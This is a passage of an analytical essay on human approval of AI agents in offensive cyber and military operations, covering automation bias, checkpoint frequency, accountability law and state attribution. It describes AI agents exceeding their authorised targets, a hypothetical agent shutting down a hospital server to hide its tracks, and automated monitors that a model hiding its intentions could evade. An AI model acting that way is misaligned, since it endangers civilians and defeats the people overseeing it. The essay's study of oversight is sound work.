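Psychologists studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, long before AI agents existed. It leads people to follow bad advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems that the machine did not flag (errors of omission).

In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed decades of experiments, many of them on pilots and other operators of complex systems. They found automation bias in experts and beginners, and in teams and individuals. Neither training nor instructions reliably prevented it. They also found that people became complacent, and stopped monitoring a machine closely, mainly when other tasks competed for their attention. Parasuraman had shown in 1993 that complacency is worse when an automatic system's reliability is constant. People caught about a third of the system's failures in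 that case, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied.

An officer who approves one intrusion while managing three others is in a similar position. But these experiments mostly used simple alarms and flight simulators, and an agent that explains itself in fluent prose could strengthen or weaken the bias.

Newer experiments have found this with AI too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one with 2,784 participants, who corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra effort. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had given it.

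People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on searching luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare, but people had got used to answering no and stopped looking sooner.

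This may partly explain why players of the browser game, where a third of commands were threats, did so much better than Anthropic's testers, who each saw one dangerous command, though the tasks were too different to be sure. A safer agent can also make its reviewer worse at catching bad requests, because she will look less carefully when there are fewer to find.

Not everyone defers to machines. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in a study published in 2024. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. People who knew the least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew the most came closer to the right level of trust. A short course on AI could therefore make an officer too trusting. But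 the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and they had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, which most approval prompts don't require.

### The Patriot and Lavender cases

US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait and killed its crew of two. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery's crew had waited. On 2 April, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

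The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot operated largely automatically, a design meant for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, the batteries engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Nearly everything flying past them was friendly, so even a very small error rate was likely to kill someone. The crews could refuse to fire, but they had little time and almost no independent information.

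The officers who reviewed targets marked by Lavender, an Israeli army AI system, seem to have had more time than they used. *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported in April 2024, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The army reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Checking the target's sex catches almost none of those errors, because men wrongly marked as militants also pass the check.

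The Israeli army replied that its analysts check each target independently, that it did not use AI to identify militants, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack. Outsiders cannot settle this disagreement because the main evidence is anonymous testimony on one side and an official denial on the other.

If the report is right, a shortage of time is unlikely to explain the 20-second reviews. Reviewing 37,000 names at that speed takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each it would take about 6,200 hours, which 30 officers could do in about five weeks. An army at war may not want to wait that long or spare 30 officers, but it could choose to. The Patriot crews could not choose to take more time once the Tornado appeared on their screens.

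### How often to ask for approval

The main argument for fewer checkpoints is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. Fewer requests leave more time for each, and a person who approves a whole plan can see how its parts fit together. Anthropic's figures support the claim about fatigue, since testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 to 5 percent as prompts accumulated.

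Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect with a simulated reviewer who catches every dangerous action until she has done C reviews, after which her reliability falls with each further one. Her reliability r after ℓ reviews is

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a C of 25 catches every dangerous action in her first 25 reviews, but by the 65th she catches only a fifth of them. Turan applied this to 125 actions by a coding agent, with software deciding which ones to send to the reviewer.

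| Reviews before she tires (C) | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if she sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything is worse in each row. An attacker could also exploit it by hiding one malicious request among dozens of harmless ones. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and that no real people took part. Even under that assumption, a reviewer who gives six approvals is as reliable as one who gives none. Fatigue is therefore a good reason not to ask 300 times, but it does not explain why an operation should have 5 checkpoints instead of 10.

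With more checkpoints, reviewers have less to judge at each one and can refuse before the agent has done so much work that refusing seems wasteful. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves only a high-level plan "cannot catch a low-level argument error", such as a wrong address in an otherwise sensible command.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared checking during a task with checking once at the end. They had earlier found that people who notice something wrong go back to the last point they know was right, inspect the steps one by one, correct the error and have the agent redo the rest. If each step has a 95 percent chance of going right, all the steps go right about 60 percent of the time in a ten-step task and about 21 percent of the time in a thirty-step task. Checking late therefore means more steps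 to inspect and redo, while checking too often wastes time on correct work. Their model places checks to minimise the expected total time. In an experiment with 48 people, this reduced completion time by 13.54 percent compared with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred it.

In the model, people recognise an error when they see its result, but Dissanayake and colleagues' participants often did not. The model also measures the harm from an error as lost time. That works for a shopping agent, which can put the right item in the basket on its second try, but an intruder can't undo a theft. People have to check acts like that beforehand, even if checking later would save time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes letting agents finish a unit of work and then showing people the whole batch. This suits unreleased code but not break-ins, which would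 already have happened by the time anyone reviewed them.

The evidence therefore supports checks during a long task rather than one at the end, and a few dozen requests at most rather than hundreds. It does not identify the best number between about 5 and 50. A sensible commander would add checkpoints until they cover the acts that are hard to undo, but stop sooner if tests show that reviewers are missing more problems.

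No published study seems to have varied how many approvals a military or intelligence team gives during an offensive cyber operation. Yu and colleagues came closest, but their participants could step in whenever they liked, and a wrong target was only a machine outside the permitted part of a test network. Nobody has measured whether trained officers would notice that a target belonged to an ally, or would refuse an operation that their general wanted. Even for defenders, *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security analysts, leaves to future work a controlled comparison of triaging alerts with and without AI.

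### Whether review costs too much speed

The speed argument is that a side that waits for people will lose to one that does not. The opinion essay in The Cipher Brief applies this argument to cyber defence and calls it a matter of arithmetic. The industry tracker it cites puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first attack at under a day, and projects that this will fall to an hour by the end of 2026 and a minute by 2028.

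Whether human review is practical depends on how much time there is before the attack. A ten-minute review uses less than 1 percent of a day and about 17 percent of an hour, but it is useless if the attack comes within a minute. These averages are for the first attack anywhere in the world, so most networks will have longer. Attacks already under way leave less time. The security firm CrowdStrike found that criminals who broke into a network in 2024 took 48 minutes on average to move to a second machine, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. A person on duty would have time to review a response to the average attack but not to the fastest.

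In that situation, a defender can let software act first and have a person review the action afterwards, if it is easy to reverse. Disconnecting an infected laptop for an hour does little harm, but disconnecting a hospital's main server could do a lot, so somebody should decide beforehand which machines the software may not act on. The essay argues that rules should distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

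The argument is much weaker when defence means disabling an attacker's computer in another country. Attackers often work through hijacked machines, which may belong to a school or a clinic. A government can usually block the traffic at its own border within seconds, then take ten minutes to find out who owns the machine before disabling it.

Espionage can nearly always tolerate the delay, as GTG-1002's campaign could. If a group attacks 30 targets with six approvals each and spends ten minutes on every approval, the reviews take 30 hours, or about four days' work for one person, spread over the whole campaign. Waiting for the reviewer to wake up may take longer than the review, but a night shift can solve that. Exceptions include cases where the victim is about to repair the flaw or has started to investigate. An effects operation timed to support an air raid may also have only minutes, though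 its planners can approve the main steps before the aircraft take off.

Checking an AI's work can be much easier than doing it. An agent may take four hours to find a way into a server, while a person may take two minutes to look up who owns it. The essay overlooks this difference when it argues that human reviewers add little unless they redo the AI's work, which would leave little point in using the AI.

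### Remedies that researchers have tested

Planted test cases have the best record for improving human review. Airport security software adds fake weapons to some bag images so that screeners see targets more often and supervisors can tell who misses them. Wolfe's group reported in 2007 that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards.

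The benefit may not last long. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 50 percent of hidden errors when the task came straight after one in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are tiny, and a visible failure made no overall difference to later tasks, but the results suggest that one test a month would do little. In a campaign with six approvals, a commander could plant two bad requests, so that the reviewer would expect about a quarter of all requests to be bad. The software would have to ensure that a planted request never ran, even if the reviewer approved it.

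Adding a second reviewer does not always reduce errors. In a flight simulation that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000, crews of two made about as many errors from relying on automation as people working alone. Each person may relax because the other is there, or both may rely on the same faulty display. Two reviewers are more useful if they work separately and start from different evidence. Breast-screening programmes in several countries have two radiologists read each X-ray, which finds somewhat more cancers than one reading. For a cyber operation, one officer could review the agent's log while another, who has not seen the log, checks who owns the target.

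A dedicated watcher is another option. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), a member of the research team watched every session live and could end it at once, and the researchers saw no out-of-scope activity. The study had no comparison group without a watcher, so nobody knows whether the watcher was the reason. Yu and colleagues' participants had to supervise the agent and get results at the same time, which may be why so many of them strayed.

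There is less direct evidence that requiring written reasons improves review. In another experiment from 2000, Skitka and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. They checked the automation more and made fewer errors than other participants. But being answerable for a decision differs from filling in a box, and a busy officer can paste in the agent's own summary or have another AI write the reason.

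Reviewers find it harder to fake a judgement if they have to make it before seeing the machine's. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs which made people think before taking an AI's advice, for example by deciding for themselves first, reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least. At a checkpoint, the software could show the reviewer the facts about a server, ask whether the agents should enter it, and only then reveal what the agent recommends. *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON, proposes that operators type a prediction of what the agent is about to do before they approve it. The abstract describes how to measure whether this catches more misbehaviour, but reports no results.

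The companies that make coding agents have mostly chosen to ask people for approval less often. OpenAI's automated reviewer caught 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent went too far, though Trębacz and colleagues warn that it would not reliably stop a model that hides its intentions. At Cursor, another maker of coding tools, Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only about 7 percent of chats now interrupt the user. This is a reasonable way to save people's attention for the most important requests. But these reviewers judge whether an action harms the user or departs from what the user wants. In an offensive operation, the user wants to break into someone else's network, so a reviewer built for office work would need a different definition of harm before a commander could rely on it.

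### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone follows them. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms. He concluded that people cannot do most of what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who has the final say, and that official can take the blame for errors that the system's designers made likely.

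In cyber operations, for example, a minister who would never let software attack foreign networks on its own might agree if told that a human approves every break-in. If that human catches 14 percent of bad requests, the minister has accepted most of the risk while believing that someone has dealt with it.

Governments can accept Green's argument and still keep human review. Even a weak review stops some mistakes, and most of the people in Yu and colleagues' study kept their agents closer to the permitted targets than the agent stayed on its own. Green wants to reverse the burden of proof, so that before an agency uses an algorithm, it has to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives should be able to reject the case. For secret operations, a committee with security clearance would have to take the public's place. The agency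 would also need new evidence, because a reviewer's record with coding tools is weak evidence of whether she would spot an ally's server. It could test the reviewers it intends to use in exercises on a copy of a foreign network, with bad requests planted for them to catch.

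## Who is responsible for what no one approved

An AI agent's most harmful action may be one that no one approved. Suppose that during a war an officer approves entry into a military supplier's network so that AI agents can copy missile designs. The request mentions only the supplier, but the supplier rents its servers from a company that also hosts a hospital on the same network. Two hours later, without anyone's approval, an agent shuts down one of the servers to hide its tracks, and the hospital loses its patient records for a day. A patient dies of an allergic reaction that the records would have warned the doctors about.

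The officer can fairly reply that she approved only a break-in. The engineers who built the agent did not choose the target, the general who ordered the operation had never heard of the server, and the company that trained the AI model may not have known about the operation.

### The responsibility-gap argument

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible, even though people set the machine going. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. He argued that operators are responsible for a machine because they control it, and that to control it they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives. Nobody can fully predict a machine that learns, so its makers and users lose some of that control. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

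Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and considered who might answer for the attack. He thought it would be unfair to blame programmers who had warned about the weapon's limits, or a commander if the weapon really chose its own targets. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, since a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths.

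For the hospital, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. The officer who approved the entry neither controlled the shutdown nor could foresee it.
3. Nobody else had both control and foresight.
4. So no one is responsible for the shutdown.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

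### Replies to the premises

The first premise is plausible only if "foresee" is read fairly loosely. A driver who never has the brakes checked cannot foresee which pedestrian the car will hit, but is still to blame for the accident. Devitt requires only that a person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and under the tracing condition responsibility can be traced back to an earlier choice. So it matters what the officer could have found out. If ten minutes searching a public register would have shown that the hosting company also served a hospital, her ignorance is a poor excuse.

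This reply needs a limit, because everyone can foresee that something may go wrong. If that were enough, the officer would be responsible for any harm the agent did anywhere. A fairer test is whether she should have expected this kind of harm and whether the risk was worth taking. She can also know in advance that an agent may be unpredictable. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, finds that AI makes unpredictable or unintended effects more likely. An officer who knows this has a reason to keep agents off shared networks, even if she cannot predict what they would do there.

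Johannes Himmelreich rejects the second premise. In a 2019 article, he argued that the case for a gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. He thinks superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command, even if the weapon determines the details. The officer could not steer the agent from server to server, but she could have prevented the loss of the hospital's records by refusing the break-in.

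But being able to prevent a harm is not enough for control. The hosting company could also have prevented the shutdown, by refusing the supplier as a customer, yet it did not control the agent. Himmelreich's reply works better for a commander who sets the agent's goal, limits and deadline, and knows how it tends to behave, than for an officer who only answers one question about one network.

The third premise is the weakest in practice, because many people shape what an agent does. Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, emphasises in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that control over a military AI system is spread across its whole life cycle. In the hospital example, an engineer could have blocked shutdown commands, a tester could have checked what the agent did to hide its tracks,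 and the general could have demanded a list of everyone on the network. After the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, developers can hardly claim that nobody could foresee an agent going beyond its task.

Even so, several small faults may not add up to a large one. Each person may have been slightly careless, but no one careless enough to deserve the blame that a patient's death seems to call for. This happens without AI too. Bo quotes a study of air strikes by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, in which the analyst blames pressure from the commander, the commander blames the analyst's estimate, and "everyone can persuade themselves, and others, that they are not to blame".

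Soldiers already make honest mistakes that kill civilians without committing a crime, so the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller thinks a responsibility gap for autonomous weapons should worry us only if it is larger than the existing one. Bo replies that nobody should accept the existing gap as inevitable, and that human and machine errors often cause each other, so it makes little sense to count them separately. Heller is right that a machine's involvement doesn't turn an honest mistake into a crime, but his comparison must also account for scale, because a flaw in one agent can recur in every network where copies of it are running.

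### Four kinds of gap

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people who discuss "the" responsibility gap are mixing up four problems:

- **Culpability:** nobody deserves blame or punishment for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot explain and justify to others what happened through them. The officer can explain why she approved the entry, but not why the agent chose that server.
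- **Public accountability:** citizens cannot get an explanation from the officials who act for them. In a secret operation, they may not even know that there is something to explain.
- **Active responsibility:** beforehand, people do not know what they are supposed to prevent, or lack the means or the motivation to prevent it.

Solving one of these problems can leave the others unsolved. A secret court martial might settle the officer's guilt while the hospital learns nothing. The agent might write a clear explanation of the shutdown that leaves nobody to blame. Active responsibility is the most useful of the four for an armed force, because it is the only one that could have saved the patient. If somebody's job had been to look for shared systems before the break-in, the shutdown probably would not have happened, and if it had, it would have been clear whom to ask about it.

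### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person protects the system and the reputation of those who built and bought it. Bo draws on Elish's work on aviation, which found that pilots were still held mainly responsible for flights even as automated systems took over more of the flying.

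In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly, and that its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was clearly at fault, but a person who is at fault can still be a crumple zone if they take more than their share of the blame.

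The officer in the hospital example is easy to blame because her name is on the only approval, and a newspaper can report "officer approved the attack" in one line. Explaining why the testers never tried the agent on a shared network would take much longer.

### Whether a checkpoint closes the gap

Supporters of checkpoints can reasonably argue that an approval creates responsibility where there would otherwise be little. The officer accepted the power to say no, and the agents could not have entered without her approval. She knew she might have to answer for the result, which should have made her more careful, as it did some of the people in Skitka's experiments. Officers also regularly answer for things they did not do. Without the checkpoint, the armed force would have one fewer person to question after the patient's death.

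The case against holding the officer responsible is that she made a decision only about the supplier. No checkpoint covered the shutdown, so her signature is no evidence that anyone accepted that risk. DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, writes in *The End of the Loop* that a human in the loop gives us "some comfort that, in the end, humans are accountable", and points out that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for how good the human involvement has to be. That comfort can do harm, because an armed force that can blame the officer has less reason to repair the agent, and the next officer will receive an equally uninformative request.

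One way to separate these cases is to ask what a careful, competent officer would have done with the same request, the same time and the same power to look things up. If that officer would have refused or asked about other users of the network, the real officer is responsible for failing to do so. If that officer would also have approved, blaming the real one makes her a crumple zone, and the inquiry should turn to whoever wrote the request form and decided that shutdowns needed no approval. Bo cites the related idea of a forced error, a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable.

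A few human approvals can close part of the responsibility gap, but only for harms that the approver had a fair chance of noticing. The fewer the approvals and the less information each request contains, the more responsibility belongs to the people who designed the procedure. They can be held responsible in practice only if someone records who they are.

### War crimes and the officer's state of mind

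Criminal courts decide only whether a particular person committed a particular crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes such as intentionally directing attacks against civilians or hospitals.

Much espionage falls outside these crimes because they require both an armed conflict and an attack. If the officer had approved the same operation in peacetime, she could not have committed a war crime, even though a patient died. The hospital's country could still prosecute her under its hacking or homicide laws, if it could identify and arrest her. What follows assumes that the wartime shutdown legally counts as an attack, although lawyers could dispute that.

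It is also unclear whether the officer directed an attack on the hospital. In its judgment on the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda, the ICC took "directing" to mean selecting the target and deciding on the attack. The officer selected the supplier but not the server, which the agent selected. Bo reports that Paola Gaeta, who led a research project on autonomous weapons and war crimes, similarly doubts whether such an attack is legally the user's act.

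Article 30 of the Rome Statute also requires a mental element. A person is guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge, unless the Statute provides otherwise. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The ICC reads that phrase as requiring virtual certainty. In the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese commander, it said the person must find it "nigh on impossible" to imagine the consequence not occurring.

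Recklessness means being aware of a serious risk and taking it without good reason. Civil-law countries have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person accepts that the harm may happen. The table shows how much the outcome depends on whether recklessness is enough for a conviction, assuming the prosecution has proved everything else.

| The officer's state of mind | Virtual certainty required | Recklessness enough |
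|---|---|---|
| Wants the hospital's system shut down | Guilty | Guilty |
| Is virtually certain that the agent will shut it down | Guilty | Guilty |
| Sees a serious risk of a shutdown and accepts it | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Never thinks about shared systems, though she should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| Checks carefully and finds no sign of a hospital | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. An early ICC decision also accepted *dolus eventualis*, but later ones rejected it. Bo's *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021) argues for including some risk-taking in the crime of attacking civilians, because this would better capture the wrong done by a person who knowingly accepts the risk of killing them. Otherwise the officer would be legally safer approving a risky operation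 than waiting until she was sure what it would hit. Opponents can cite the Statute's words "will occur", which are hard to read as "may occur", and the principle that courts should not widen crimes after the fact. The narrow view is the stronger reading of the present Statute, so Bo's argument works better as a reason to change it.

Lowering the standards would help less often than it seems. Bo herself concludes that even the lower standards would not be met in most cases where people and machines work together, because the machine changes what the person can know. The request the officer read did not mention a hospital, so the risk to one never crossed her mind and she cannot have consciously accepted it.

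Prosecutors rarely have a confession, however, so courts infer what people knew from what they did. In *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, a chapter from a NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence project, Jain (2021) argues that this practice narrows the gap. If no reasonable commander could have failed to realise that an agent would attack a civilian target, a court may presume that the accused commander realised it too and therefore intended the attack. The commander can still rebut the presumption.

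If the officer had seen reports that this agent shut down neighbouring servers in nine of its last ten operations, and a map that showed the hospital next to the supplier, a court might find that she must have known. Its task would be harder than that of the Yugoslavia tribunal, which inferred the state of mind behind the 1994 shelling of Sarajevo's Markale market from the absence of any military target nearby. Here the supplier gave the officer a lawful reason to be on the network. Jain accepts that the method works only in the most extreme cases. It also blurs the line between intent and recklessness, which he admits is a concern, though an old one.

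The ICC also concentrates on the gravest crimes, and a single death in a hospital might not be grave enough. Several states with advanced cyber forces, including the United States, China and Russia, are not members. Bo wrote in May 2025 that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system.

### Failing to stop the agent

The officer's approval may matter less than what happened in the next two hours. If a colleague on watch saw the agent preparing to shut down the hospital's server, had a working stop button and did nothing, it seems fair to blame the colleague. Bo expects failures to intervene to matter more in law as people move from carrying out attacks to supervising them.

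But the law on omissions is uncertain. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that courts apparently treat a failure to act as committing a crime only when the crime requires a particular result. The First Additional Protocol requires that an unlawful attack cause death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute punishes directing an attack regardless of the result. A country that has adopted the Protocol's version might therefore convict the colleague more easily than the ICC could.

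Bo wants a treaty to give individuals a legal duty to act and to ensure that operators can carry it out. According to the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*, it would be fair under those conditions to hold people criminally responsible for failing to stop an unlawful attack. An operation with four approvals and nobody on watch between them would not meet those conditions. Whoever decided that nobody would keep watch might be more to blame than anyone who approved a step.

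### Whether a commander answers for a machine

Article 28 of the Rome Statute offers prosecutors another route because it has a lower mental standard. Military commanders are criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or "should have known", that the forces were committing or about to commit them, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The crimes must also result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control. Unlike Article 30, the "should have known" standard could cover an officer who never thought about shared systems, but Article 28 was written for commanders of people.

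In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, also from the NATO centre's project, Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue that command responsibility can apply to autonomous cyber weapons too. They treat the weapon as a subordinate because it works within a system of command that can direct, monitor and withdraw it. Under their reading, a court considering the hospital shutdown would examine three main points.

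A commander has control only if they can actually prevent the crime. Live reports and a working way to stop the agent are strong evidence that they can. A commander who cannot communicate with an agent in a closed network may lack that ability.

**Knowledge.** If the agent listed the hospital's server before shutting it down, and the commander had time to read the list, a court could infer that the commander knew about the planned shutdown. It could not infer this from a report too long or confused to follow. But commanders have a duty to find out what the agent is doing. They must question its reports, and not understanding the technology is no excuse. If the agent had made the same mistake in an exercise, the commander should have known it might repeat it.

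Before the operation, the commander should have had the agent tested and given it a list of protected targets. Afterwards, the commander has to repair or withdraw it. If nobody can reach the agent, Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that the commander may have to warn the enemy that it is on one of their networks. The warning would probably end the operation, but it might have saved the patient.

Buchan and Tsagourias think an agent that interprets an order in an unexpected way is still under command, but a rogue agent pursuing its own goal is not, so the commander is not responsible for what the rogue agent does. The commander may therefore be liable if the agent shut down the server to hide its tracks, but may escape liability if it did so for a purpose unrelated to the mission. This is awkward, because releasing a rogue agent is arguably worse. They say a reasonable commander would not deploy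 a weapon without control over it or reliable predictions of how it will act, but under Article 28 a commander without effective control is not liable.

Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, rejects the comparison between weapons and subordinates. Commanders decide where to send all their weapons and when to withdraw them, but that control does not make a missile a subordinate. Soldiers, unlike weapons, can learn a basic morality. Spadaro also argues that Article 28 requires a complete crime by someone a court could punish, and that a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias reply that the prohibited act is enough, since a commander would still have to stop a soldier whose mental illness excused him from criminal responsibility.

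Spadaro's reading fits the Statute better, because the Statute refers to "forces" that commit "crimes". The soldier example shows why commanders ought to intervene, but not that a machine is part of their forces. Moving up the chain of command doesn't help either, because if the officer committed no crime for lack of intent, her general had no crime to prevent. Spadaro still thinks the doctrine helps establish what commanders must do to prevent war crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias's list of measures is good advice whether or not a court could convict someone for ignoring it.

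### War torts

The patient's family may want an explanation and compensation more than a conviction. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) connects this to the right to a remedy, which in human rights theory includes a hearing before an independent body and some form of reparation.

Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a way to compensate victims without finding anyone guilty. In *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016), she argues that nobody is directly liable for a war crime unless someone intended the violation or acted recklessly. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, and countries developed modern tort law largely in response to industrial accidents that nobody had intended. Crootof wanted states to be liable in a similar way for serious violations of the law of armed conflict by their autonomous weapons.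 In a 2022 article, she extended the idea to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful acts. If the hospital shutdown turns out to be a lawful accident, the family would be compensated only under the later version.

Liability would also give states a reason to be careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each operation has a 2 percent chance of causing $5 million of harm to civilians. A state that must pay for the harm should expect to pay an average of $100,000 per operation. A $10,000 check for shared systems that halves the risk would save that state a net $40,000 per operation, while a state that isn't liable would spend the $10,000 and save nothing.

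Jain also prefers to hold the warring parties responsible when individuals are not guilty enough for criminal law, because such violations often come from poor training or faulty equipment. He cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, in which the United States misidentified the building. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal thought it would be wrong to prosecute the aircrew or senior leaders for that mistake. The United States paid the victims and their families $4.5 million, a payment it described as voluntary, and later paid $28 million for the building.

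Criminal law should remain alongside war torts, as Crootof intended, because a rich state might treat the payments as a fee for harming civilians, or pay without ever finding out which officer was careless. The practical obstacles are more serious. States would have to agree to the system, and few have shown any interest in paying for lawful harm. Crootof's proposals also cover only armed conflict, so a hospital that lost its records to a peacetime espionage operation would need a wider rule. The hospital would also have to identify which state to claim from, while the agent was deleting the evidence.

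### What a record of approvals must contain

Each of these forms of responsibility needs more evidence than a line reading "entry approved, 02:14" with a name next to it, because that line is evidence against only the person named.

| Form of responsibility | What the record must show |
|---|---|
| Blame for the approver | The exact request she saw, how long she had, what she could look up, and whether she could refuse |
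| Intent or recklessness | Every warning about civilians that reached her, and her reasons for going ahead |
| Failure to stop the agent | Who was on watch, what alerts they received, and whether the stop worked |
| Command responsibility | Test results and earlier failures reported to the commander, and what the commander did about them |
| Fault in the design | Which version of the agent ran, who set its limits, and who decided which acts needed approval |
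| War torts | Which machines the agents affected, when, and with what result |

The record should also link each harmful act to the approval that allowed it. For the hospital's server, that entry would be blank. Investigators could then start with the person who decided that shutdowns needed no approval, instead of the officer whose name comes first. They would also need to see what the agent had found but left out of its request. If it had found the hospital's name an hour before asking to go further, that omission would count in the officer's favour and against the people who tested the agent.

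Somebody outside the unit should keep the record, because the unit may have reasons to change it. Even if the record stays secret, an independent body with security clearance could examine it and order compensation without publishing how the break-in worked. But the hospital would first have to learn that it could make a claim.

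## When an autonomous operation counts as a state's act

A hospital that wants compensation from a state for a cyber operation has to show who ran it and why the state is responsible for them. Investigators establish who ran it through technical attribution, by tracing the machines, tools and people behind the intrusion. Legal attribution determines whether the operation counts in law as the state's own act. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes both from political attribution, in which one government publicly blames another. An accusation alone does not entitle a government to take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps to make a wrongdoer stop. There must be a wrongful act that is legally attributable to the other state.

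Attributing an AI-run operation to a state requires evidence that links the agents to their operators and the operators to a government. The approvals that GTG-1002's operators gave are evidence that they directed Claude, but not that anyone in Beijing directed them.

Even with a complete chain of attribution, a state is responsible only if the act also broke an international obligation. International law has no general ban on peacetime spying, so a government could admit to GTG-1002's break-ins and still argue that it broke no rule. Many lawyers would reply that some intrusions violate the victim state's sovereignty.

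### The rules and the control tests

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but Chen and colleagues find that states and courts treat the rules on attribution as customary law, which binds all states.

| Article | Whose conduct it covers | When it is the state's act | If they exceed their instructions |
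|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as an army unit or intelligence agency | When they act in an official capacity | Still the state's act, under Article 7 |
| 5 | Outside bodies to which national law gives public authority | When they use that authority | Still the state's act, under Article 7 |
| 8 | Private people and groups | When they act on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | Often not the state's act |

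Most disputes about Article 8 are over the word "control". The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set the strictest test in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986. The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for the contras' abuses, because nobody had proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred.

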